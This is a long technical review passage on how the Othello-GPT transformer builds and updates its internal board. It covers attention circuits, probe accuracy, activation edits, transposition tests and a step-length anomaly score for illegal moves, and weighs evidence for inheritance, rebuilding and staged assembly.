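Head 5 handles the two steps where white moved, and head 2 handles the step where black moved. He and colleagues infer from the attention patterns that the two heads follow different players. In each row, the head listed supplies between 105% and 113% of what the feature contributes through this layer. These shares exceed 100% because the other heads' contributions are close to zero and slightly negative on balance.

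Some of the three rows reveal more than others about where the board comes from. White had just played on d-2 at step 6, so the name of that move was enough to show that d-2 was white, and rebuilding the board from the moves would need the same information. At step 7, black had just played on c-3, but the feature marks three *other* squares as black. Head 2 therefore passes on information about the board that was already computed at step 7, and it does this after only two layers, long before the board at step 7 is finished, as staged assembly predicts.

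This example covers one feature in one randomly chosen game, and the three contributions explain only a small part of L2A474's activation. Each residual stream has about 1,000 active features, so the top three could hardly account for all of it. He et al. say that most of the remaining contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning, because the model stores the same facts several times, but they don't give a figure. They calculated the contributions from a normal run, so they didn't test whether step 8 would get the colours wrong if L1M755 were missing at step 7.

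Tracing many more such circuits could be difficult, because a circuit is hard to understand when its features are hard to describe. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a similar set of features on a 6×6 Othello model and tested how well decision trees could describe them. Among features that replace the MLPs, the share that decision trees described almost perfectly (an F1 score above 0.99) fell from 58.1% in layer 0 to 1.8% in layer 5. Zhang considers complete circuit tracing on this model an open challenge.

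### The Previous Color Circuit

*From States to Dynamics* notes that research on how the model applies the rules has concentrated on flanking and flipping. Maar's bachelor's thesis gives the most detailed account of how colour information moves between steps. He calls the mechanism the Previous Color Circuit and describes it as a rough approximation of what the attention layers do.

In his account, mine-heads and yours-heads copy the colour of every disc from earlier steps, reversing the labels where necessary. The MLP then only has to add the new disc and flip the trapped ones. Heads typically give less weight to steps further back, and they write a colour more strongly if the disc flipped at the step they are reading. So the result is approximately the colour the disc received when it last flipped. This resembles the last-touch rule, but the heads don't have to find the last touch, because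 it tends to outweigh the other steps.

Maar checked this against the weights. He passed the directions for "mine", "yours" and "flipped" through the OV circuits and measured how closely the results matched the direction that separates "yours" from "mine". The colours the heads wrote were largely as he expected, and the flipped direction had the biggest effect.

He had also expected the heads to write "not flipped" whenever they marked a disc as "mine", but the flip results surprised him, so the heads' effect on colours is better established than their effect on flips.

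Different heads also cover different regions of the board, as Maar found when he mapped how strongly each head in the first four layers turns an earlier flip into a colour. Each head has a limited number of dimensions for its values (64 in this model, if the width of 512 is split evenly among eight heads), so covering only part of the board may help it keep information about different squares more clearly separate.

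### One disc over four steps

Maar's example concerns the disc on D3 around step 19. Black moves at even-numbered steps in this game, which fits a count from zero. Black flips D3 to black at step 16. At step 18 it is still black, but the model's rough board has it as white. At step 19, when black is about to move, D3 enters layer 1 with the label "yours", which again means white.

The heads of layer 1 change this to "mine", or black. Maar split their output by step and head, and the result supported his explanation that the flip at step 16 had outweighed the later mistake. The table shows how such a vote could work. **All the numbers in it are invented**, and it treats several heads as one. Black counts as positive and white as negative, after any reversal of labels.

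| Step read | State of D3 at that step | Weight | Signal | Weight × signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | misread as white | 0.40 | −1 | −0.40 |
| 17 | undecided | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | flipped to black | 0.20 | +4 | +0.80 |
| 15 | still white | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | | +0.30 |

The sum is positive, so the heads write "black". If the flip had the same weight as an ordinary label, the sum would have been −0.30, and the mistake from step 18 would have remained.

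White's move at step 19 flips D3 again, and the neuron L1N1411 detects this flip in the same layer. D3 is therefore "yours" before and after layer 1. A probe applied only at those two points would miss both the recovered colour and the flip.

In this example, the layer retrieves the disc's colour from before the latest move and then updates it. A person following a score sheet would make the same update, but the layer gets the earlier colour from a weighted mixture of several unfinished boards. The next layer can repeat the process with better boards. If step 19 had strictly inherited its board from step 18, it would have copied the mistake.

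### How well the circuit fits

Maar tested the circuit on 64,000 games. He kept only the parts of the residual stream that lie along four directions: "flipped", "mine", "yours" and the average residual stream. Leaving out empty squares, the colours that probes read from the resulting attention output matched those they read from the real output on 81.8% of squares. Agreement varied widely with the layer, the step and whether the square was on the edge of the board, reaching 97% for some combinations.

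A filled square has only two possible labels, so guessing would give about 50% agreement if they were equally common. An average board has about 34 filled squares, so at 81.8% agreement the simplified circuit and the real heads differ on about six of them. The comparison is with the model's own output, not the true board, so a square counts as a success if both versions give the same wrong label. Maar doesn't report how often the heads leave a label unchanged, which would be a useful baseline.

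Some of the remaining 18.2% may come from the set-up. Maar notes that he forgot to include a direction for newly placed discs, which matters most for discs that have never flipped. If he included layer 0 in the average, that would also have widened the gap, because the heads of layer 0 read the steps before any of them holds colours or flips. Part of the gap must also come from things the circuit leaves out, and Maar concludes that the model does something more complicated than the circuit.

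With the flipped direction alone, agreement was 76.8%. Adding the "mine" and "yours" labels raised it by only five percentage points, which suggests that earlier flips supply most of the information. But the flipped direction overlaps with "yours", and Maar mentions removing the overlap only for his map of the heads. If he left it in for this test, the labels contribute more than five points.

He says the labels have a stronger effect on the rim, although he had no plot to show it. This would make sense in Othello because corner discs can never flip and edge discs can flip only along the edge, so there are fewer recent flips to go by.

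Flips and labels are both results computed at earlier steps, so which of them contributes more matters less for the question of where the board comes from. The reduction to four directions removes most of the information those steps hold about the names of their moves. If the heads used only the names, as rebuilding requires, agreement should have dropped much further. This is the broadest evidence so far for staged assembly, but it comes from a single student project that nobody appears to have repeated.

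### Accuracy by layer and step

Maar also mapped how accurately a probe reads the colours of filled squares at each layer and step. In every layer, the probe is very accurate up to a certain step and then gets worse. At first sight, this looks like strict inheritance.

At one move per layer, however, only the boards at the first four steps would be correct after layer 3. Suppose the model did as well as Garg's no-flip summary on all the later ones, with 81% of squares right. Its average over 59 steps would then be:

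(4 × 100% + 55 × 81%) / 59 ≈ 82%

Measured accuracy after layer 3 is 98.3%, so the model must already have good boards for far more than four steps. Each extra layer improves many steps at once, as it would if the model were revising rough boards for all steps in parallel.

Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained on different layers point in similar directions, which also suggests gradual revision. The model seems to store "D4 is mine" in much the same form throughout, so a later layer can strengthen or cancel an earlier layer's label without converting it first.

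The decline over the course of a game could come from longer chains of dependent flips, or from heads having to spread their attention over more steps. The first few steps may look especially good because the model memorised the boards, as there are only 244 possible sequences of four opening moves.

Nanda and colleagues also suggest that the model may have simpler ways to find legal moves late in a game, when most empty squares are legal anyway. For each step, they compared the earliest layer at which the probe had all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the model's top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. It also happened when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. The researchers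 can't tell whether the model doesn't fully compute the board because it has these shortcuts, or learned the shortcuts because it has difficulty computing the board.

### When old colours win

Because attention weights hardly depend on the moves, a head can't skip the steps at which a disc still had its old colour. He et al. suggest that OV circuits may inevitably retrieve such outdated boards. Later boards, or flipped features at the current step, often make up for them, but sometimes the old colours outweigh these corrections and the model predicts wrongly. They present this as speculation and leave it to future work.

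This could easily happen with the invented numbers for D3. If the flip at step 16 had twice the weight of an ordinary label instead of four times, the sum would have been −0.40 + 0.40 − 0.10 = −0.10. The heads would have written "white", and L1N1411 would have had no black disc to flip.

A disc's earlier colour can also help the model correct an error, for example when the neuron L1N421 misfires after a move on A4 and pushes B4 or C4 towards the wrong colour. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* lists seven games in which B4, C4 or both should have been "mine", giving nine such discs in total. The model represented one of them as "mine" in layer 1, five in layer 3 and three in layer 4. In one game, it represented C4 as "yours" after layer 2, had no clear colour for it after layer 3 and represented it correctly after layer 4. Heads that bring in the disc's earlier colour could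 explain these corrections, though the note doesn't trace which components made them.

If outdated boards cause many of the model's errors, the model should be most likely to get a disc's colour wrong just after the disc flips, especially if it had kept its old colour for a long time, because most of the steps a head can read still show that colour. Under strict inheritance, how long the disc had kept its old colour shouldn't matter. Sorting the model's errors by this length of time would help distinguish the two explanations, using only the existing probes and games.

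## What do edits to the internal board show about updating?

Li and colleagues sorted squares by how many moves ago each had last changed state. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had changed neither very recently nor long ago, which suggests that changes take a while to register. This is consistent with attention heads retrieving outdated colours. Researchers can test more directly how the model uses its internal board by editing that board during a run.

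### Pushing one disc to the other colour

Training a probe means adjusting its weights until its answers match the true board. To edit a board, Li and colleagues keep their non-linear probe fixed, choose the board they want, and adjust the residual stream instead:

new x = x − α × gradient of loss(p(x), B′) with respect to x

Here x is the residual stream at one step, B′ is the target board, p(x) is the probe's output, and the loss measures how far p(x) is from B′. The loss rises fastest along its gradient, so subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from x moves p(x) closer to B′. A few rounds are enough to make the probe output the new board.

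An edit to the internal board doesn't always last. In one example, Li and colleagues turned the disc on C4 black, and the next layer turned it back. When they repeated the edit after each layer, the later layers no longer reversed it. They explain that later layers draw on earlier boards, which the edit hasn't changed. If so, the reversal would be a sign that disc colours pass between steps. But the edited step also keeps other information, such as which squares have been played and which discs have just flipped, and a layer could restore C4 from that.

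The best results came from editing the last step of the game after each of layers 3 to 7. Starting earlier meant changing layers in which the board is still unreliable, and starting later left the model too little computation to work out new legal moves. (An appendix calls a start one layer later the best, but lists an error of 0.22 for it, against 0.12 in the main results.)

The test had 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For each one, Li and colleagues took the model's N highest-scoring moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the board the edit was meant to produce. They counted the illegal moves in this list and the legal moves missing from it as errors. Because the list has only N places, each illegal move in it leaves out a legal one and so counts as two errors.

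Without an edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors per case on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. Editing reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. The unreachable boards provide the stronger evidence because no legal game leads to them. The model can't have memorized which moves usually follow them, so it must be computing its predictions from the edited board.

The same edits can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of a chosen move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares with the largest effect were almost always those that made the move legal.

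### Adding a direction

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition:

new x = x + α × d

Here d is the linear probe's direction for the wanted state and α is the strength. They made this addition at every layer. They also tried erasing discs by adding the "empty" direction for a filled square.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient steps | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.723 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
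| Erase a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Editing the internal board by vector addition is at least as accurate as the gradient method and much simpler, so the model itself appears to use the mine/yours/empty directions. Erasing a disc works even though discs never leave an Othello board and the one that was erased still has its move in the list of moves.

These counts depend only on how the model ranks its moves, so they could hide large differences in probability. Baldwin points out in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* that in Nanda's first experiments the model gave newly legal moves much less probability than moves that were legal both before and after the edit.

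Nanda and colleagues also varied which layers they edited, and found that the predictions changed properly only if they edited enough layers. They suggest that the residual stream may still hold information from earlier layers that contradicts the edit, or that the network may repair its own computation after a disturbance, as language models sometimes do.

### Taking back a flip

In another experiment, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its flipped feature. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on a board where that disc hadn't flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

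Subtracting the flipped direction removes about 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for changing the colour directly. The model's predictions therefore depend on the flipped direction, but the model may not use flips to work out colours. The flipped direction overlaps with "yours", so subtracting it also weakens "yours". Repeating the test with the "yours" component removed from the flipped direction would show how much of the effect comes from the flip itself.

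The experiment also does not test the last-touch rule, because under that rule a flip matters most to later steps. To test the rule, a researcher would have to subtract the flipped feature at the step where the disc flipped, then read the disc's colour several moves later.

### Edits in a single layer

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu edited the model's internal board one layer at a time. They chose two possible next moves at some point in a game, for example C5 and E3 after D3, C3, C4. They ran the model on the game that continued with E3, but replaced its internal board with the one that C5 would have produced. A successful edit would make the model's move scores resemble those from the unedited game with C5.

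On average over 50 games, the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although linear probes read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. A model with four layers and one head per layer gave results similar to those of the eight-layer model.

It makes sense that edits fail in the last layers, because the model has little or no computation left to find the legal moves on the new board. After layer 7, only a fixed linear map remains, which turns the residual stream into move scores. After layer 6, only one layer remains before that map. Many of the neurons that Singh and colleagues linked to legal-move patterns are in layers 5 and 6, and by then they have already responded to the old board, so a probe can still read the board after the model has largely finished using it.

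Single-layer edits can work very well at the right depth. Baldwin, who trained a similar eight-layer model on 5 million random games, changed two discs at once by adding vectors after layer 3. The newly illegal moves disappeared and the newly legal ones received as much probability as the rest. (The report numbers layers from 1, so this is its layer 4.)

Other edits had side effects. Turning A1 from white to black also turned B2 black, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap. The model then gave too little probability to the legal move B4. This prediction fitted the model's internal board after the edit, but Baldwin had meant to change only A1.

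### Replacing the whole board

To change many squares together, Baldwin ran the linear probe backwards. An approximate inverse of the probe's matrix turns a chosen set of scores, three for each square, into a new residual stream:

new x = (inverse of probe matrix) × (wanted scores)

This vector replaces everything the step contained, including whatever the board probe can't read. Baldwin inserted boards from other games this way in roughly 28,000 trials. The model's moves fitted the new board best when the replacement came after layer 3 or 4. The new board then stayed nearly intact up to the output, with some noise that Baldwin attributes to attention bringing in information from the real game.

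When the replacement came too early, the board mostly went back to that of the real game. The edit had overwritten the information at the current step, so the real board must have come back through heads that read earlier steps. Those steps therefore still supply the board after the first layers.

But earlier steps contain both the names of their moves and rough boards, and the heads could have used either. The speed of the recovery would help show which they used. If the heads take only the names, the model has to rebuild the board from the start, which should take about as many layers as it did the first time. If they take rough boards, one round of attention could restore most squares at once. The replacement also deletes the latest move and the order signal, which the heads need to tell the two players apart, so a fair test would have to put both back.

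Baldwin also edited the model's representation of whose turn it was, which a linear probe finds with over 99% accuracy. Adding the probe's "black to play" direction when white was to move left the internal board unchanged at first, but over the next few layers the model swapped most of the "mine" and "yours" labels. It could still do this when the edit came after layer 2, though the new board contained mistakes and results were poor for the first few moves of a game.

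The heads are a plausible explanation. In He and colleagues' model, a mine-head finds the right steps partly by using a feature at the current step that shows who has just moved. If the edit reverses a similar signal, the head will read the other player's steps and bring back reversed labels, without any change at the earlier steps. The board at the current step can evidently still change in these layers, and what the heads bring in can rewrite much of it.

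### The same board under other rules

*MetaOthello* tests whether one network can track the boards of games with different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost of the discs it traps. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, the starting board is different, and a move is legal next to any disc of the mover's own colour. The researchers trained models on 20 million games of ordinary Othello mixed with 20 million games of a variant, then trained separate probes for each game.

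Researchers edited the internal board by adding vectors in all eight layers, using either the probe for the game being played or the probe for the other game. The other game's probe worked nearly as well, even for DelFlank, where matching directions from the two probes had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67, compared with 0.95 for NoMidFlip.

The same move produces different boards in the two games of each pair, but the model represents those boards in largely the same way. The directions encode the board that results from an update, not the rule that produced it, so editing along them can't reveal how the model updates. *MetaOthello* also cautions that editing every layer may make the change too strong, and it leaves single-layer board edits to future work.

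Another experiment in the paper tests the update more directly. Some move lists are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. While the model processed such lists, the researchers added a direction that represents "this is NoMidFlip". Adding it after layer 4 made the model favour moves that fit NoMidFlip but hardly changed how well a probe could read the NoMidFlip board. The model seems to have worked out the squares under both rules by then, with the edit only affecting which version it used to predict moves.

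In the model trained with DelFlank, the edit worked much earlier, after layers 1 and 2, and it did change the board. Adding the DelFlank direction after layer 1 raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board after layer 4 from 67.1% to 77.4%. As with the edits to whose turn it was, the model was still computing the board in the early layers, so an edit there could change the result.

### Which step the edits change

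The board edits all take place at the step where the model is about to make its prediction. Li and colleagues say this directly. Nanda and colleagues don't name the step in their formula, but they use the same set-up and describe their late-game test as editing "a timestep > 30".

| Work | Step with the edited board | Layers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | current | after layers 3 to 7 | 0.12 errors |
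| Nanda and colleagues | current, following Li's set-up | every layer | 0.10 errors |
| *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* | current | one at a time | works mainly in middle layers |
| Baldwin, whole board | current | one at a time | best after layers 3 and 4 |
| *MetaOthello* | current, following Nanda's set-up | every layer | wrong game's probe nearly as good |

These experiments show that the model uses its internal board at the current step to choose its next move, but not how it produced that board. The edits change the board after the model has computed it, so they should succeed whether the model inherits the board, rebuilds it or assembles it in stages.

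Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that two systems can have the same map and the same way of finding routes, and so agree on every question about the mapped area, even though only one of them can map somewhere new. Wu accepts that the edits show Othello-GPT has an internal board that it uses for prediction, but argues that any other ability needs separate evidence. Wu is writing about learning new games, but the same reasoning applies to updating. Two models with identical upper layers would respond identically to an edit in those layers, even if one had carried its board over from the previous move and the other had rebuilt it from scratch.

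Calling the board a "world model" does not settle the question of updating either. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose criteria for the term that require a network to represent the current state of its world, but they leave the effects of actions on that state to future work.

### What an edit at an earlier step would show

Suppose a game opens D3, C3, C4, and a researcher changes E5 from white to black in the model's internal board at step 2 but makes no edit at step 3. Black's move to C4 doesn't affect E5, so the colour of E5 in the internal board at step 3 will show whether the model has carried the change forward. If it has, white gains a third legal move, F6, which traps the black discs on E5 and D4 against the white disc on C3.

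| Hypothesis | E5 at step 3 | Effect on the predicted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | black, yours | F6 joins C5 and E3 |
| Rebuilding | white, mine | none |
| Staged assembly | pushed towards black | F6 gains probability if the push is strong enough |

The effect of an edit also depends on its layer, because a change made after layer 3 at step 2 can reach step 3 only from layer 4 onwards. Editing one layer at a time could therefore show the depths at which colours pass between steps. Under strict inheritance, the finished board must pass from one step to the next, whereas under staged assembly, edits to the unfinished boards in the early and middle layers should have the largest effects.

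If E5 stayed white at step 3, that wouldn't establish rebuilding. Step 1 also holds the correct colour, and heads that read it could outweigh the false colour. The model may also have learned the colours of the starting discs as constants. A better test would use a longer game, pick a disc that flipped many moves ago, and change its colour at every step since then. It would have to leave the names of the moves readable, because rebuilding depends on them.

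None of the papers in the table reports an edit confined to earlier steps. The circuit that He and colleagues traced would be a good place to try one. Removing the feature that marks three discs as black, at step 7 alone, would show whether step 8 depends on it. Maar's test of the Previous Color Circuit came close to such an edit, but it only removed some of the information that the heads read and didn't insert a false board to see where it would appear.

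Some indirect evidence suggests that later steps use earlier boards. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* compares two influences on how the model represents a square: a direct one, from predicting the very next move, and a "pre-cached" one, from helping predictions at later steps. For the 16 squares in and around the centre, the direct influence generally becomes less important relative to the pre-cached one as the game goes on. If that is right, steps late in the game represent the board partly to help the predictions that follow. But the comparison doesn't show how a later step would respond if an earlier step represented a different board.

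### Legal moves before a finished board

Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. To see what the model would predict at each depth, they applied its final output map to the residual stream after every layer. Over whole games, the top predicted move was illegal 21.5% of the time after layer 0, 4.9% after layer 4 and 0.1% after layer 7.

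The board still seems to matter late in the game. Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 boards from beyond step 30, which reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, almost as large an improvement as in their main test. They raise the possibility that the model starts with a simple guess and uses the board to refine it in later layers.

The result seems to conflict with *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, where late-game edits had little effect, but those edits changed only one layer, while Nanda and colleagues changed every layer. If the model can compute a legal move in several ways late in the game, or restores its original board representation after an edit, editing one layer could easily fail where editing every layer succeeds.

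The early guesses also complicate the test at an earlier step. A false disc might pass to the next step without changing the predicted moves, because a simpler circuit had already found them. Researchers would need to probe the later board as well as count legal moves.

### Removing most of the current step's work

Maar made a discovery that looks at first like evidence for inheritance. In a normal run, the MLP in layer 7 receives the residual stream built up through layers 0 to 6, plus the output of layer 7's attention heads. Maar replaced the first part with the much earlier stream from after layer 0:

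normal input = stream after layer 6 + layer 7 attention output

changed input = stream after layer 0 + layer 7 attention output

He then predicted moves from the output of this MLP. Across 1,024 test games, the share of top choices that were illegal rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. If he scored about 59 predictions per game, that is an increase from roughly 4 illegal moves to 37 out of some 60,000. The F1 score for legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961. This score is harder to keep high because it counts the whole set of predicted moves, not just the top choice.

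The MLP in layer 7 can therefore do nearly all of its work without direct access to what layers 1 to 6 added at the current step. Nearly everything else it needs must come through the last round of attention. By then the model has finished computing the boards at earlier steps, so the attention heads could be retrieving one of them.

However, attention heads can read the current step as well as earlier ones. Maar left their input intact, so when the model was predicting move 31, for example, the heads in layer 7 still had the full stream from layer 6 at step 30. A head that attends to step 30 can copy the board from that step into the attention output, which then passes the current board to the MLP. Some heads do attend to the current step. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* assigns about a quarter of the heads in layer 7 to a type that attends to the latest move or the one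 before it, and another quarter to yours-heads, whose steps include the current one.

A researcher could separate the two sources by repeating the experiment while preventing layer 7's heads from attending to the current step. If the predictions stayed accurate, the model would have to be getting most of the board from earlier steps and combining it with the little information about the latest move available at layer 0. If the predictions became much less accurate, the heads had probably been passing along the current step's own board.

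## Does the same board reached by different moves produce the same state?

Another way to test the internal board, without editing it, is to compare two games that reach the same board in different ways. Such a pair is called a transposition. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the chess example of *d4, d5, c4* and *c4, d5, d4*, which lead to the same board.

The Othello opening D3, C3, C4 also has a transposition, because black can play the same two moves in the opposite order:

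| Move | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| 1, black | D3 turns D4 black | C4 turns D4 black |
| 2, white | C3 turns D4 white | C3 turns D4 white |
| 3, black | C4 turns D4 black | D3 turns D4 black |

Both games end with the same seven discs in the same colours and white to move, so white can reply with C5 or E3 in either game.

In Othello, the board and the player to move determine which moves are legal for the rest of the game. (Chess also needs castling and en passant rights, which depend on earlier moves, as *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes.) A model that kept only the board and the player to move would therefore continue the same way after two openings that reach the same position. A model that assembles its board from the move history might not, because its attention heads read different earlier steps. In the circuit that He and colleagues traced, for instance,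 the colours came from three separate steps.

The activations at step 3 can't be identical, because the latest input is C4 in one game and D3 in the other. It would be fairer to add C5 and B5 to both games and compare the activations at step 5. The board, the latest move and the discs it flipped are then the same, and the move lists differ only at steps 1 and 3.

Two Othello move lists that lead to the same board always contain the same moves, because every move fills its square for good, but the same moves in a different order can lead to a different board. Compare D3, C3, C4, C5, B3 with D3, C3, B3, C5, C4. In the first game, white's C5 traps the black disc on C4 and turns it white. In the second, black plays C4 after C5, so the disc stays black. Every other square matches, yet white can play E2 or F4 only after the first game.

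### Merging and separating histories

A model should treat the first pair of games alike and tell the second pair apart. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a test for each in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. In both tests, a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1%.

The merging test, called compression, uses boards that were reached in at least two of 1,000 simulated random games. For each board, the model generates 30 continuations to the end of the game after one opening that leads to it. The test then checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after another opening that leads to the same board. If the model rejects even one move, it fails on that board.

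For the separating test, or distinction, they took two different boards after the same number of moves. They looked for the shortest continuations that are legal from the first board but not from the second, such as E2 in the example above. The test has two scores:

recall = share of these continuations that the model accepts after the first game only

precision = share of the continuations the model separates in this way that really are legal from the first board only

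Looking only one move ahead isn't enough to test whether a model tracks the board, because different boards can have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A model that always gave every column the same probability would predict a legal move on more than 99% of boards without tracking the board at all.

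They tested the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had released:

| Model | Merging | Separating, precision | Separating, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The merging test is strict in that the model has to accept every move in 30 continuations. These contain well over 1,000 moves, because random games soon diverge and the shared boards therefore come from early in the game. But the test allows large changes in a move's probability. If there are ten legal moves, the random-game model gives each about 10%, and it would still pass if one of them dropped to 2% after the other opening. A model could therefore score 0.98 and keep some information about which moves led to the board.

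Passing both tests doesn't show how the model computes its board. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model accepts exactly the legal next moves at every step, it accepts all the right continuations. Such a model would pass both tests whether it carried its board over from earlier moves, rebuilt it or assembled it in stages.

Their experiments on taxi routes show that a readable state doesn't guarantee merging. They trained a transformer on random walks through Manhattan, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 99% of the time. The model separated different states almost perfectly, but it passed the merging test for only half of them. When the test covered only the next turn, the model scored 100%.

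Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting what comes next, but not for representing different histories that lead to the same board as the same state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that, on the same kind of taxi data, representations were more compact when training also encouraged the model to form belief states, which are summaries of the history that contain everything needed to predict what comes next.

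### Is the championship model really so different?

Vafa and colleagues write that the two Othello models look similar on existing measures. *From States to Dynamics* goes further and takes their result as a sign that a model can almost always make legal moves, and its board can be read almost perfectly from its internal state, even though it is probably memorising patterns in its training games.

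However, Li and colleagues had already found that the championship model made far more illegal moves than the other model and that its board was harder to decode. It had also trained on far fewer games, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the type and number of games.

The merging score of zero is hard to interpret too. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a model trained on their games will give some moves slightly more than 1% and others slightly less. The order of the opening moves may also reveal something about the players, so the model could reasonably predict different moves from the same board. If a move has a probability of 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after the other, the model can fail on that board. Over 30 long continuations, this could easily happen even to a model that tracks the board perfectly.

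A model trained on good play may also be less likely to track the whole board. A commenter on *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* expects that a model trained to play perfectly would end up ignoring whatever doesn't affect the best move.

### Replacing some of the moves

Vafa and colleagues also had the models play whole games, replacing some of the models' moves with either a random legal move or the legal move that the model ranked lowest. The table shows the share of games that stayed legal to the end.

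| Chance of replacing each move | Championship model, random move | Championship model, lowest-ranked move | Random-game model, random move | Random-game model, lowest-ranked move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

If each move has a 1% chance of being replaced at random, about 55% of 60-move games have no replacements. The 66% in the second row therefore means that only about a quarter of the games with a replacement stayed legal.

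Part of this comes from the championship model's ordinary error rate, which Li and colleagues put at 5.17%. If its errors were independent, about 6% of games would stay legal at a replacement rate of 10%, close to the 5% in the table. But at a replacement rate of 50%, the model makes only about 30 moves of its own, so about 20% of games should stay legal. Only 1% did, so the model seems to get worse in games that experts wouldn't play.

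Replacing moves makes both the sequence of moves and the board unfamiliar, so we still can't tell which one causes the trouble. A researcher could separate the two by giving the championship model an unusual order of moves that reaches a common tournament board.

### Learning a new task from a few boards

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the model relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two openings that lead to the same board, whatever the labels are, and often give different answers for different boards.

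All 210 openings in the test used the same ten moves in different orders, so a model could not appear to recognise boards just by checking whether two openings contained the same moves.

| Transformer before the new task | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Learning Othello didn't help the model treat identical boards alike, and it made the model more likely to confuse different ones. The model confused boards more when they had the same legal next moves, so it seems to have relied partly on the moves it would predict rather than on the full board.

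This result need not conflict with the finding that probes can read the board accurately. In Li and colleagues' model, the last layers turn the board into move scores, and further training may depend mostly on what those layers contain. The result also came from a different network, with 12 layers and a width of 768. The paper gives two figures for how often this network's top move is legal, about 90% and nearly 100%. If the lower figure is right, the network tracked the board much less accurately than Li and colleagues' model.

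A more direct test would compare the activations after two routes to the same board. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) does this for a different state-tracking task by measuring how many active neurons two histories share:

overlap = MLP neurons active after both histories / MLP neurons active after either

Applying this measure layer by layer to the two five-move games that end in C5 and B5 could show where their internal states converge. If the states still differed in late layers, the model would not have a board state fully independent of the game's history. That result wouldn't distinguish rebuilding from staged assembly, because either could leave traces of how the board was reached. Under rebuilding, the two games start from different move lists, and under staged assembly, the heads read different rough boards.

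### How far the activations move at each step

*From States to Dynamics* looks at successive steps of a single game. If zₜ is the residual stream after layer 5 at step t, the step length is the distance between it and the vector one step earlier:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

Typical distances change over the game, so the researchers compare each one with the average μₜ and the spread σₜ at the same move number in legal games:

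gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

The minus sign makes unusually *short* steps score high. To judge the move at step t, they compare the four steps starting there with the four before:

Sₜ = √2 × (average of gₜ to gₜ₊₃ − average of gₜ₋₄ to gₜ₋₁)

They tested this score on games in which they had replaced one move with either an illegal move or another legal one, leaving the rest of the list unchanged. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

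| Illegal moves | Measured in | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | residual stream | 0.68 |
| On an empty square, but flanking nothing | residual stream | 0.76 |
| On an occupied square | residual stream | 0.60 |
| All kinds | best sparse autoencoder | 0.75 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network for dictionary learning, the method that He and colleagues used. The sparse autoencoders here had 8,192 features. The researchers tried eight types and measured the distance between the lists of feature strengths instead of between the original vectors.

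The scores of legal and illegal moves overlap heavily. At the threshold the researchers chose for the residual stream, the detector catches 66% of illegal moves but also flags 32% of legal ones. If one move in 50 were illegal, only about one alarm in 25 would be correct. A linear probe trained on labelled examples does much better, with an AUROC of 0.94, using only the step at which the move was played. Most of the information about legality is therefore available without comparing steps.

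It is also unclear why illegal moves shorten the steps. Each move swaps the mine/yours labels of the discs already on the board, except those it flips. A move that flips nothing therefore changes more labels than a legal move would, which should make the step longer. The step might be shorter because no flipped features are present, or because the model represents the new board more weakly. The researchers didn't test any cause by intervening on the activations, and leave this to future work.

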